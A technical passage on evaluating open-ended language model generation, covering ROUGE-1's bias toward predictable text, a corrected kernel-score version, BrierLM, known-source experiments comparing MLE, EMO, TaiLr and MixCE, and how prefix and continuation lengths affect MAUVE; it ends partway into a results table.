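ROUGE-1 may fall only slightly when a continuation differs from the reference, since function words match in almost any pair of English texts. Researchers can measure this background overlap by scoring each continuation against the reference for a different prefix. If a model scores 0.31 with the correct references and 0.27 with the mismatched ones, only 0.04 of its score depends on the prefix. A model that scores 0.30 and 0.24 has a lower ROUGE-1 but follows its prefixes more closely by this measure.

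### Expected overlap in a one-word continuation

A more basic problem is that a model can get a higher ROUGE-1 by moving away from the human distribution. Suppose people complete "She poured the tea into a" with "cup" 60 percent of the time, "mug" 30 percent and "glass" 10 percent. For a one-word continuation, precision, recall and F1 are all 1 if the word matches the reference and 0 if it does not. The expected score is therefore

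Σ P(w) Q(w)

Suppose people finish a sentence with one of three words, choosing "cup" with probability 0.6 and the other two with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Scored on that word against a single human reference, a model that samples with the same probabilities has an expected ROUGE-1 of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. A model that always writes "cup" has an expected score of 0.6, although it never produces the other two words.

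Always choosing the most common word gives the highest possible expected score, because the expected score is a weighted average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Lowering the temperature of the perfect model to 0.5 would raise its score from 0.46 to 0.53. A higher ROUGE-1 score can therefore mean that a model's texts have become more relevant, or only more predictable.

The loss that EMO adds to MLE has a similar property. It is the average distance between a token drawn from the model and one drawn from human text. If that distance were 0 for identical tokens and 1 for all others, the loss would equal 1 minus the expected overlap. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that when the human distribution covers several tokens, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on one of them. They derive a modified version to address this, and the MLE part of the training loss also counteracts this tendency.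 EMO's advantage over MLE in ROUGE-1 could still come partly from a narrower distribution.

### Clipping in longer texts

In longer texts, clipping prevents a model from getting the highest score by repeating the most common word. To see how much this helps, suppose people write texts of n words, choosing each word independently from "cup", "mug" and "glass" with the same probabilities as before. The best fixed text is the one with the highest expected overlap if the model writes it every time.

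| Length | Sampling from the human probabilities | "Cup" repeated | Best fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 words | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 10 words | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

For two-word texts, the best fixed text is "cup mug". For ten-word texts, it contains "cup" six times, "mug" three times and "glass" once. Repeating "cup" now scores much lower than sampling from the human probabilities, but a model that writes this fixed text every time still scores higher than a perfect copy of the human distribution.

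For any text length and vocabulary, a model could repeat one text for a given prefix and score at least as well as human writers on expected ROUGE-1. Expected ROUGE-1 is an average over the texts a writer or model might produce, each with its own expected overlap with human writing. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so at least one text that humans might write scores as high as their average.

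In real text, such a continuation would use common words about as often as people do and add the most likely names and topic words from the prefix. Greedy decoding may not find it, because greedy text often gets stuck in loops and clipping penalizes the repeated words.

### A ceiling from a second continuation

A perfect model's expected ROUGE-1 is below 1, because it equals the expected overlap between two independent human continuations of the same prefix, which is 0.46 in the tea example. Without this reference value, readers can't tell whether a score of 0.35 is low, close to human or suspiciously high.

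Researchers can estimate the ROUGE-1 ceiling by asking people to write a second continuation for a few hundred of the prefixes, with the same length limit, and scoring it against the original. Lin used a similar method for summaries, scoring each human summary of a document against the others and averaging the results. Each text's score is its best match among the references, so a fair comparison needs the same number of references for human and machine texts.

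If the "human" texts in an experiment were actually generated by a known model, that model can easily generate the second continuation. The researcher should use the same decoder that produced the original texts.

If the ceiling is 0.33, an increase from 0.29 to 0.32 is consistent with a better model, while an increase to 0.37 suggests that the model's texts have become too predictable. But a model can score at the ceiling even when the distributions differ. In the tea example, a model that writes "cup" 72 percent of the time, "glass" 28 percent of the time and never writes "mug" also has an expected overlap of 0.46, because its overuse of "cup" raises the score as much as its other errors lower it.

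### Subtracting the overlap between samples

A small change to the score fixes the incentive to be predictable. Let x and x′ be two independent samples from the model for the same prefix, y the reference, and s the overlap between two texts. The corrected score is

2 s(x, y) − s(x, x′)

The second term penalizes a model whose samples are too similar to each other. In the one-word case, the expected score is

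2 Σ P(w) Q(w) − Σ Q(w)² = Σ P(w)² − Σ [P(w) − Q(w)]²

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the model, and the second is zero only when Q equals P. The score is therefore highest when the model matches the human distribution.

| Probabilities of cup, mug and glass | Overlap with the reference | Overlap between samples | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 (human) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
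| 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 (temperature 0.5) | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.72, 0, 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A score is proper if no distribution has a better expected score than the true one, and strictly proper if every other distribution has a worse expected score. Gruber and Buettner (2023), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, describe a family of proper scores called kernel scores. The score discussed here, with its sign reversed, is one of them. They note that a single sample from the true distribution is enough to compute a kernel score, so one human continuation per prefix is enough.

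The family requires a similarity measure that behaves like a dot product between vectors, and clipped word overlap does. We can represent each text as a vector with one entry for "contains 'the' at least once", another for "contains 'the' at least twice", and so on for every word. Each entry is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false. The dot product of two such vectors is m, the number of clipped matches. *On Valid Optimal Assignment Kernels and Applications to Graph Classification* (2016) uses the same measure under the name histogram intersection kernel.

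F1 also qualifies, because 1 / (C + R) is a valid kernel and the product of two valid kernels is valid. Recall does not, because it changes when the two texts are swapped. The correction lowers the score of the best fixed ten-word text in the earlier example from 0.85 to 0.70 and leaves the score for sampling from the human probabilities at 0.78.

The corrected ROUGE-1 is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose people write "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, while a model writes "red bus" and "blue car" equally often. Each word has the same frequency in both distributions, so the model gets the maximum expected score without ever producing a phrase that people write. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the stronger condition a kernel must meet for its score to be strictly proper. Word overlap doesn't meet this condition because it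 ignores word order and which words occur together.

The correction needs at least two continuations per prefix, and papers that average several runs already have them. With five runs, a researcher can average the five overlaps with the reference, double the result, and subtract the average overlap of the ten possible pairs of samples. If one model averages 0.31 against the references and 0.33 between its own samples, its corrected score is 0.29. A model with averages of 0.33 and 0.42 would score higher on ordinary ROUGE-1 but only 0.24 after the correction.

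### BrierLM

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) use the same correction in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, but with exact matches instead of word overlap. Their model, CALM, predicts a vector that represents several tokens at once. It can generate samples but can't provide the probability of a given text, so they could not compute its perplexity.

They turned to the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. In the form where higher is better, the score for an observed outcome y is

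2 Q(y) − Σ Q(x)²

Two samples are enough to estimate the Brier score. The estimate is 1 if at least one sample equals y, −1 if both samples give the same wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. Its average over many pairs of samples is the exact score.

To compute BrierLM, the model reads the start of a human text and generates the next tokens twice. Brier-1 compares only the next token with the human one. Brier-2, Brier-3 and Brier-4 compare the next two, three and four tokens, and count a match only if all the tokens agree. BrierLM is the geometric mean of the four averages, multiplied by 100. All four have their highest expected value when the model matches the human distribution, so a model can't improve BrierLM in expectation by becoming too predictable.

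To validate BrierLM, Shao and colleagues compared it with cross-entropy at many points during the training of ordinary autoregressive models. The two had a Pearson correlation of −0.966 and a rank correlation of −0.991, which are negative because a better model has a higher BrierLM and a lower cross-entropy. On WikiText-103, the final BrierLM scores were 6.05, 7.07 and 8.98 for models with 281, 465 and 849 million parameters. These scores are far below 100 because even a perfect model would rarely produce the exact next four tokens.

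The correlations show that BrierLM tracks progress within one family of models trained with one objective. Longer training improves almost any reasonable measure, so a high correlation across checkpoints is a fairly easy test to pass. Shao and colleagues did not compare objectives such as MLE and EMO, or check the score against human ratings. Each of the four estimates is unbiased, but their geometric mean has a small bias and is undefined if a small sample makes one of them negative.

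Shao and colleagues recommend BrierLM for diffusion models too, because it avoids the likelihood bounds that make these models' perplexities hard to compare. But it can't replace ROUGE-1 in the prefix protocol, because exact matches are too rare in long texts. If two samples agreed on each token 30 percent of the time, two 80-token continuations would be identical less than once in 10⁴¹ pairs. BrierLM therefore covers only the first four tokens after a human passage, too few to show a model drifting off topic. The corrected ROUGE-1 gives partial credit, so it can use the whole continuation, but it ignores word order.

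## Reading the scores together when the true source is known

Nobody can compute the probability that people would write a given text, so experiments on human writing cannot show directly whether a better score means a closer match to P, the distribution the reference texts come from. Researchers therefore replace the human texts with samples from a language model, the source. They can compute the source's probability for any text, so they know P exactly. They then train a second model on the samples and compare its distribution, Q, with P.

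### Early experiments

*SeqGAN* (2016) used this design to test adversarial training, in which a generator is trained to produce output that a second network can't distinguish from real data. The source was an LSTM, an older type of neural network, with random weights, and it generated 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens each. The score was the average negative log-likelihood of a trained model's samples under the source. The paper calls this a "perfect evaluation metric" because the source stands in for a human judge.

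This score is the logarithm of generative perplexity with the true source as the scoring model, so the model being evaluated can improve its score by producing less varied text.

*Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (2017) repeated the test with a new adversarial model, LeakGAN, and also scored the source's own samples. The paper treats those samples' score, 5.75, as the limit of performance. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) beat that limit by lowering the temperature of an ordinary MLE model.

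| Samples | Negative log-likelihood under the source |
|---|---|
| MLE, baseline in the adversarial papers | 9.04 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| The source itself | 5.75 |
| MLE, temperature 1 (Caccia and colleagues) | 9.40 |
| MLE, temperature 0.4 (Caccia and colleagues) | 5.50 |
| MLE, temperature 0.001 (Caccia and colleagues) | 4.58 |

The two MLE baselines differ, so comparisons between the papers are approximate. But a model at a temperature of 0.001 gets the best score in the table, although it generates practically the same sequence every time. LeakGAN also used a lower temperature for generation than for training, which may explain part of its lead over SeqGAN.

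### EMO's experiment with GPT-2 Large

Ren and colleagues applied the prefix protocol's scores to a case where the true source was known. They used a public dataset of ancestral samples from GPT-2 Large, with 250,000 paragraphs for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 with each of four objectives and scored ancestral samples from each copy, again over five runs and three seeds.

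| Score | MLE | TaiLr | MixCE | EMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-set perplexity | 70.1 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| Perplexity under the source | 114.46 | 95.22 | 79.46 | 55.85 |
| MAUVE (×100) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 83.4 |
| ROUGE-1 | 34.59 | 34.95 | 35.31 | 37.37 |
| ROUGE-L | 29.85 | 30.09 | 30.26 | 31.17 |

The test set here consists of the source's paragraphs, and perplexity under the source is generative perplexity scored with GPT-2 Large. ROUGE-L is a variant of ROUGE-1 that counts only matching words that appear in the same order in both texts.

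Ren and colleagues treat test-set perplexity as a measure of recall, meaning how much of the source's text a model covers, and perplexity under the source as a measure of precision. They conclude that EMO balances the two best. EMO also had the highest MAUVE score on all six of their datasets of human-written text.

The objectives rank MLE, TaiLr, MixCE, EMO from best to worst on test-set perplexity, and in the reverse order on perplexity under the source and both ROUGE scores. Lowering the temperature of a single well-calibrated model could produce the same pattern, so EMO may have matched the source better or may only have learned a narrower distribution.

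### The source's perplexity on its own samples

GPT-2 Large's perplexity on its own samples, S, would help to separate these explanations, but Ren and colleagues do not report it. The analysis that follows is not theirs, though it uses only their results and the formulas for the two perplexities.

A perfect copy of the source would score S on both perplexities. Test-set perplexity cannot fall below S, because its logarithm is ln S plus the forward KL divergence per token, so lower is always better. Perplexity under the source can fall below S if the model's output is too predictable, so its target is S.

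Even without S, the test-set perplexities show that MLE matches GPT-2 Large best in forward KL divergence. EMO and MLE differ in this divergence by exactly the log of their perplexity ratio, ln(74.9 / 70.1), or 0.066 nats per token. Over 80 tokens the difference adds up to 5.3 nats, so the MLE model gives a typical text from the source about 200 times the probability that the EMO model does.

MLE's test-set perplexity also limits S to at most 70.1, apart from estimation error. MLE, TaiLr and MixCE all have a higher perplexity under the source than that, so their samples are too unlikely and a lower value would bring them closer to the target. EMO's 55.85 is harder to interpret:

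- If S is below 55.85, EMO is still above the target and is the closest of the four.
- If S is between 55.85 and 66.6, EMO has passed the target but is still the closest.
- If S is between 66.6 and 70.1, MixCE is closer.

In the last two cases, EMO must be narrower than the source, because the entropy of its samples cannot exceed ln 55.85 per token.

Earlier measurements suggest that S is low. Holtzman and colleagues measured GPT-2 Large's perplexity on its own ancestral samples as 22.7, and Pillutla and colleagues measured it as 30.1. If S were that low here, EMO would have moved a long way toward the target. But both groups used different prefixes and lengths, which affect perplexity. Ren and colleagues do not give the lengths for this test, and the limit of 70.1 also depends on both perplexities coming from texts of similar length and context.

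A model's score can match the target exactly even when its distribution is wrong. If the human probabilities in the ferry example belonged to a known source, S would be 3.7. A model that wrote "dawn" 89.3 percent of the time and "purple" the other 10.7 percent would also have a perplexity of 3.7 under that source, because its overuse of the most likely word would offset its overuse of the least likely one.

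The trained model's perplexity on its own samples, which reflects its entropy, would show this error. If EMO's perplexity on its own samples were 45, its reverse KL divergence from GPT-2 Large would be ln(55.85 / 45), or 0.22 nats per token. If it were 30, the divergence would be 0.62. If MLE's were 80, its divergence would be 0.36, so EMO would be closer to the source than MLE with a perplexity of 45 but further away with 30.

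### MAUVE and ROUGE in the same experiment

EMO's MAUVE score is the best evidence that EMO did more than narrow the model's distribution, because MAUVE falls when a model leaves out whole kinds of text. EMO lowered perplexity under the source by 51 percent and raised MAUVE by 5.9 points, while TaiLr lowered perplexity by 17 percent without improving MAUVE.

This evidence is not decisive, because narrowing can raise MAUVE when the original distribution is too broad, as nucleus sampling did for GPT-2, and because MAUVE cannot detect lost variety within a cluster. Ren and colleagues also do not report how one set of GPT-2 Large paragraphs scores against another, which would show how close 83.4 is to the practical maximum.

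They describe ROUGE as another measure of recall, but it improves from MLE to EMO while test-set perplexity gets worse. Because ROUGE-1 is also higher for predictable text, EMO's 2.8-point gain could come from a better match or a narrower distribution. EMO gains only 1.3 points on ROUGE-L, which accounts for word order.

### TaiLr's experiment with image captions

An earlier test by Ji and colleagues is easier to interpret, although they also omit the source's perplexity on its own samples. They trained an LSTM on image captions to serve as the source, then trained two more LSTMs on 10,000 of its samples, one with MLE and one with TaiLr.

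| Samples | Test-set perplexity | Perplexity under the source | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 22.64 | 31.64 | 33.27 |
| TaiLr | 22.42 | 26.91 | 28.91 |
| The source's training texts | not reported | not reported | 30.83 |

S can be at most 22.42 here, so both models are above the target, and TaiLr is closer to it. TaiLr's samples also overlap less with one another than MLE's do, as measured by Self-BLEU, so its lower perplexity under the source does not seem to come from repetitive output.

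Knowing the source also lets researchers check the probability a model gives to individual texts. Ji and colleagues took 20,000 samples from the source and progressively damaged them by repeating, deleting or replacing tokens. They then subtracted each text's log-probability under the source from its log-probability under the trained model. The model trained with MLE gave damaged texts too much probability, and its error grew with text length, while the error of the model trained with TaiLr stayed nearly constant.

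### MixCE's bigram experiments

If the source is simple enough, researchers can compare the two distributions directly. Zhang and colleagues used a bigram model, in which the probability of each word depends only on the word before it. A table with one row for each preceding word describes such a source almost completely. Zhang and colleagues built some tables at random and others from word pairs in 5,000 web texts, with vocabularies of 20 to 1,000 words. Many entries were zero, so some word pairs were impossible.

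They drew 50,000 training sequences from each source and trained a small neural bigram model with each of six objectives. Since P was known, they could test objectives that are impossible to compute on human text, including the exact mixture of cross-entropies that MixCE approximates. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each learned row and the true one, averaged over rows, and the average probability that the model gave to impossible pairs. These are the results for the web-text source with 1,000 words, averaged over five seeds:

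| Objective | Divergence from the true table | Average probability of an impossible pair, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (MLE) | 0.0810 | 150 |
| Reverse KL | 0.330 | 6 |
| Mixture of both KLs | 0.0750 | 117 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.302 | 19 |
| MixCE, exact | 0.0744 | 114 |
| MixCE, approximate | 0.0794 | 142 |

Training with reverse KL nearly eliminated impossible pairs, but the learned table was four times as far from the true table as MLE's. A score based only on bad output would have ranked reverse KL first, even though it matched the true table worst. With perfect optimization and a flexible enough model, reverse KL would also recover the true table, so it failed partly because the objective is hard to train.

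The approximate version of MixCE, the only one usable on human text, beat MLE in 15 of the 20 combinations of source and vocabulary size, tied in three and lost in two. The improvements were small, 2 percent in the table above and at most about 9 percent elsewhere. For the source in the table, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about ±0.0002, so the difference there is unlikely to be due to chance.

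Zhang and colleagues chose the mixing weight for each source by comparing the learned table with the true one, a comparison that is impossible with human text. For the mixture of KLs, the best weight on forward KL was 0.99 in 15 of the 20 settings and 0.9 in the rest. A small amount of reverse KL helped, but the best objectives were still mostly MLE.

These sources test only how well a model learns word pairs. They also provide clean training data, and one argument for MixCE is that it handles noisy data better. So the small gains here do not rule out larger gains on human text.

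### Diffusion samplers on a known Markov chain

*Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) used a similar source to test the scores on diffusion models. The source was a Markov chain, also called a bigram model, built from web text with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

A diffusion model normally uses a neural network to estimate the probabilities of the hidden tokens. Tang and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation from the chain, so any remaining error had to come from the sampler, the procedure for choosing which positions to fill at each step and how to fill them. They generated 512 texts of 1,024 tokens for each setting.

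For every sampler, they reported the negative log-likelihood of the samples under the source together with its two parts, the divergence from the true transitions and the entropy of the generated ones. All values are in nats per token:

| Sampler | Steps | Negative log-likelihood | KL divergence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, left to right | n/a | 4.12 | 0.25 | 3.87 |
| MDLM | 8 | 5.26 | 1.07 | 4.19 |
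| MDLM | 64 | 4.25 | 0.34 | 3.91 |
| MDLM | 1,024 | 4.12 | 0.25 | 3.87 |
| LLaDA | 8 | 4.30 | 1.32 | 2.98 |
| LLaDA | 16 | 3.52 | 1.18 | 2.33 |
| LLaDA | 1,024 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.26 |

The exact sampler's divergence is 0.25 rather than 0 because about 524,000 transitions are too few to estimate every row of the table precisely. MDLM reaches the same values at 1,024 steps. At 8 steps it fills many positions at once without coordinating them, and 8.5 percent of its token pairs fall outside the source's normal set, compared with 0.01 percent for the exact sampler.

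LLaDA, another masked diffusion model, first fills in the tokens it predicts with the most confidence. At 1,024 steps, its samples have a perplexity of 13.4 under the source, far below the exact sampler's 61.4, but its divergence is more than five times as large. One sample consists mostly of variations on "the same time". At 8 steps, its negative log-likelihood is close to the exact sampler's only because low entropy offsets a large divergence, the same kind of cancellation as in the ferry example.

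These results do not show that LLaDA behaves this way in normal use. Tang and colleagues attribute the repetition to LLaDA's reliance on confidence, and in this test the confidence came from a chain that models only token pairs, not from a trained network.

They also scored samples with GPT-2 Large. When they sharpened the probabilities of an ordinary left-to-right bigram sampler, generative perplexity fell from 688.4 for exact sampling to 1.27 at the strongest setting, while the variety of the text collapsed. Choosing samplers by low perplexity would therefore have ruled out exact sampling, the only correct sampler in the comparison.

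MAUVE detected the damage when Tang and colleagues sharpened SEDD, but it largely failed to detect the errors from using too few steps. In their tests of ReMDM, a sampler that can mask a token again after choosing it, divergence from the source fell from 1.08 at 8 steps to 0.26 at 1,024, while the MAUVE score stayed high and changed only slightly.

Each setting had 512 generated texts, about a tenth of the recommended number, so MAUVE may have missed differences that a larger sample would reveal. Text from a bigram source is also mostly incoherent, so GPT-2's vectors may separate good and bad samples less well than they would for ordinary writing.

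## Choosing the dataset, the prefix length and the continuation length

Human texts, unlike texts from a known source, can't be supplied at any length a researcher wants. The researcher therefore has to choose a dataset and decide how long a prefix the model reads and how long a continuation it writes. These choices can change MAUVE more than a new training objective does.

### Published settings

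In the EMO paper, Ren and colleagues chose different prefix and continuation lengths for each dataset. On Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences, they gave the model 5 tokens of human text and generated 25, while on stories they gave it 35 and generated 80. *RankGen* (2022), which presents a model for ranking possible continuations, uses a much longer prefix of 256 tokens, and *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) adopts that setting for one of its tests of the OPT models.

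| Source | Year | Dataset | Prefix tokens | Continuation tokens | Human share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillutla and colleagues | 2021 | Web pages | 35 | Whole text up to 1,024 | At least 3% |
| Pillutla and colleagues | 2021 | Stories | 50 | Up to 512 | At least 9% |
| *RankGen* | 2022 | Wikipedia, books | 256 | 120–130 | 67% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2023 | Wikipedia, web pages, stories | 50 | Up to 512 | At least 9% |
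| Ren and colleagues | 2023 | WikiText-2, WikiText-103, WebText | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Ren and colleagues | 2023 | Penn Treebank | 5 | 25 | 17% |
| Ren and colleagues | 2023 | WritingPrompts | 35 | 80 | 30% |
| Ren and colleagues | 2023 | AG News | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Cen and colleagues | 2026 | Varies | 20 or 35 | 80 | 20% or 30% |
| *TextLDM* | 2026 | Four datasets | 40–60% of each text | The rest | 40–60% |
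| *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* | 2026 | OpenWebText | None | 512 | 0% |
| *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* | 2026 | OpenWebText | 128 | 128 | 50%, but scored without the prefix |

Texts can be much shorter than the upper limit on their length. In the MixCE experiments, human texts averaged 124.5 words on Wikipedia, 304.5 on web pages and 332.5 on stories, so the 512-token cap rarely affected the Wikipedia texts.

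### What each dataset brings

WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 contain Wikipedia articles with spaces around punctuation marks, at signs around hyphens inside words, and equals signs around headings. The standard versions also replace rare words with a placeholder, while the raw version that Zhang and colleagues used keeps the original words. A model without fine-tuning writes ordinary punctuation, so the difference in format alone could lower its MAUVE score. The placeholder can also inflate ROUGE-1, because Google's package strips the brackets around it and counts the rest as a word. Two texts that contain the placeholder then match on it even if they share no real words.

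WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 share the same test articles and differ mainly in the amount of training text, so good results on both are evidence from only one kind of writing. Ren and colleagues list 36,700 training samples for WikiText-2 and 1.8 million for WikiText-103. They also list 4,360 test samples for each, about the number of lines in the test file. Many of those lines are blank or hold only a heading, so they are too short for a 20-token prefix and an 80-token continuation. Anyone using these files should report how many texts remain after removing short lines.

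Penn Treebank consists of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The usual version for language modeling is lowercase, has almost no punctuation, and replaces numbers with the letter N. Each line is one sentence of about 20 words, so a test with a 5-token prefix and a 25-token continuation covers little more than a sentence. It can reveal bad grammar or odd word choices, but not a loss of topic between paragraphs. AG News items are also short, with a headline followed by a sentence or two of summary, so a 10-token prefix often contains only the headline.

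WritingPrompts pairs suggestions from a Reddit forum with the stories that users wrote in response. In the MixCE examples, each text starts with the suggestion, which takes up much of the prefix. In one example, a suggestion about a world where touching "the one" creates an urge to kiss takes up about 40 of the 50 tokens, leaving room for only a few words of the story. With a 35-token prefix, the model would have to finish the suggestion before starting the story. Some entries aren't stories, such as a published example in which a user asks for feedback on their writing.

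OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of web pages, and later released a part of it that researchers use. GPT-2 learns little about new subjects or formats from fine-tuning on this text, so a comparison of training objectives depends more on how each one changes a distribution the model has already learned. Results on WebText may therefore not carry over to a domain that is new to the model.

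Diffusion researchers often use OpenWebText, the public reproduction of WebText. For its test without a prefix, *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* joins pages end to end and cuts them into windows of 512 tokens, so a window can start in the middle of one page and end in the middle of another. A language model rated the windows for coherence from 0 to 10. The human-written windows averaged 3.96, probably because many of them switch pages, and GPT-2 Large's text averaged 2.02. A model that copied this human distribution perfectly would also switch subjects abruptly.

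This problem is worse in LM1B, a collection of about a billion words of news, because its sentences are in random order. In a long window of LM1B sentences, the human text changes subject after almost every period, so a model that stays on topic is further from P than one that does not. LM1B can still test single sentences, and *Learning from Context* (Wald, 2026) uses it to check whether diffusion models keep track of a sentence's subject. The paper also uses Text8, which is Wikipedia text reduced to lower-case letters and spaces. GPT-2 saw little text of this kind in training, so its perplexities and text vectors are less reliable on Text8.

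### How the prefix affects the scores

Researchers normally compute MAUVE on the prefix and continuation together. Every generated text then has a human partner with the same opening, and the two sets cover the same subjects in the same proportions. Let u be the prefix and v the continuation. The human texts follow P(u)P(v | u), and the generated ones follow P(u)Q(v | u). The prefix probabilities cancel in the forward KL divergence, leaving

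KL = Σ P(u) KL( P(v | u) ‖ Q(v | u) )

Without a prefix, the divergence also includes the model's errors in writing openings. If a model diverges from human writing by 0.05 nats at every token, a 100-token text has a total divergence of 5 nats. A 20-token human prefix reduces this to 4 nats, and a 50-token prefix to 2.5. MAUVE sorts the texts into clusters, which can lower this divergence further but cannot raise it, so a longer prefix leaves less for MAUVE to detect in a text of fixed length.

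The effect also depends on how the researcher turns a text into a vector. MAUVE's default vectors mostly reflect the end of a text, which limits the direct influence of the prefix. Averaging the hidden states of all tokens increases that influence, because GPT-2's states over the prefix are identical for the human text and the generated text that shares its prefix. With 128 prefix tokens and 128 new ones, half of the states in each average would be the same.

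An embedding model with a short input limit makes this worse. Two of the models that *ACTG-ARL* lists stop at 75 and 128 tokens by default. The 75-token model would embed only about 25 tokens of the continuation after a 50-token prefix. The 128-token model would embed almost none of the continuation after a 128-token prefix, so MAUVE would be close to its maximum for any model under test, even a bad one.

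A longer prefix also narrows what can reasonably follow. The first five tokens of a news story may leave its subject open, while the first 50 may name the people, the place and the event. Two human continuations of the longer prefix will usually share more words, so the ceiling for ROUGE-1 is higher and a model can match more names and topic words. ROUGE-1 scores are comparable only when the prefix length is the same.

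Published tests that change only the prefix length are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, where 5-token prefixes and continuations of up to 50 tokens gave much lower MAUVE scores than other papers reported with at least 128 prefix tokens. The paper attributes this to short prefixes allowing more varied text, which may be far from the human reference. With 256 prefix tokens and continuations of up to 128 tokens, OPT models with 350 million to 2.7 billion parameters scored between 0.81 and 0.88 under nucleus sampling. The two tests also differ in continuation length and in some of the decoders, so they do not show how much of the difference in scores came from the prefix.

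The two OpenWebText tests in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* can also be roughly compared. One used no prefix, and the other compared only the continuations of 128-token prefixes.

| Text | MAUVE, no prefix, 512 tokens | MAUVE, 128-token continuation | GenPPL, no prefix | GenPPL, continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.95 | 0.92 | 18.9 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium, nucleus | 0.81 | 0.80 | 10.1 | 16.6 |
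| SEDD | 0.89 | 0.88 | 69.2 | 113.0 |
| MDLM | 0.87 | 0.87 | 73.9 | 155.3 |

MAUVE hardly changes, but this is weak evidence that the prefix doesn't matter, because the texts also differ in length and the continuation test used only 80 texts per side. Generative perplexity rises in every row, including the one for human text. Shorter texts give the scoring model less context for its predictions, so a perplexity of 28 can be normal for human text in one test and far too high in another.

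A cleaner experiment would take human texts of at least 180 tokens and always have the model write tokens 101 to 180, using the 20, 50 or 100 tokens before token 101 as the prefix. Scoring only the 80 new tokens would show what the extra context contributes, without changing the length or the amount of shared text.

### What happens as continuations get longer

Pillutla and colleagues measured MAUVE at increasing maximum lengths, with the same limit for human and generated text. They expected the score to fall because generated text tends to drift off topic as it gets longer, and it fell steadily for every size of GPT-2. Other measures did not show this decline. The Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of the text vectors, even improved with length under nucleus sampling.

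*RankGen* keeps the outputs of all methods at roughly 120 to 130 tokens. It also cuts both human and generated texts at the end of a sentence, which made MAUVE vary less in early tests.

However, longer outputs can also raise MAUVE. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) presents a decoder that discourages repetition but tends to stop too early. A correction for length raised the average output from 89 to 102 tokens and MAUVE from 92.8 to 96.1, while measures of diversity and coherence barely changed. The correction lengthened only the generated texts, which probably brought them closer in length to the human ones. This is compatible with the finding of Pillutla and colleagues, who lengthened both sets of texts and so gave the model more room for errors.

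Cutting existing texts to different lengths can also change the models' ranking. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* cut the texts from its test without a prefix, keeping as many whole sentences as fit within each length limit. ELF-L is a larger model related to the diffusion model ELF-B.

| Text | Average tokens before cutting | Limit 128 | Limit 256 | Limit 384 | Limit 512 | Limit 1,024 |
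|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 493 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 Large, nucleus | 483 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| MDLM | 493 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ELF-L | 932 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Between limits of 384 and 512 tokens, GPT-2 Large's MAUVE score rises by 0.25 and ELF-L's falls by 0.67. The writing cannot have changed that much in 128 tokens, so a likelier cause is the way the texts end. At limits of up to 384 tokens, almost every text is cut at the end of a sentence. At 512, most human and GPT-2 windows fit whole and often end in the middle of a sentence, while ELF-L's longer texts are still cut at the end of one. MAUVE's default vectors are very sensitive to the last token, so this difference alone could separate ELF-L from the human set. At 1,024 tokens, ELF-L's texts are also almost twice as long as the human ones.

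Length can also change the size of a training method's advantage. When Zhang and colleagues raised the generation limit from 128 tokens to 320 and then 512, MixCE's lead over MLE grew. Accumulating errors could explain this. Suppose one model has a 1 percent chance of a bad token at each step and another has a 0.5 percent chance. After 25 tokens, 78 percent of the first model's texts and 88 percent of the second's would have no bad token. After 80 tokens, the figures would be 45 and 67 percent.

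The difference in this example is largest at about 140 tokens, where it reaches 25 percentage points. At 512 tokens it is only 7 points, because almost none of the texts from either model are still clean. A very short continuation can therefore hide an improvement, and so can a very long one if the score depends on the share of clean texts. Testing at two lengths, such as 80 and 300 tokens, would show whether a result depends on continuation length. The dataset needs enough human texts that reach the longer length, which rules out Penn Treebank and AG News.

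### EMO's results on six datasets

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and OPT-125M with four objectives on each of their six datasets. The table shows MAUVE scores under ancestral sampling, multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | GPT-2, MLE | GPT-2, TaiLr | GPT-2, MixCE | GPT-2, EMO | OPT-125M, MLE | OPT-125M, TaiLr | OPT-125M, MixCE | OPT-125M, EMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
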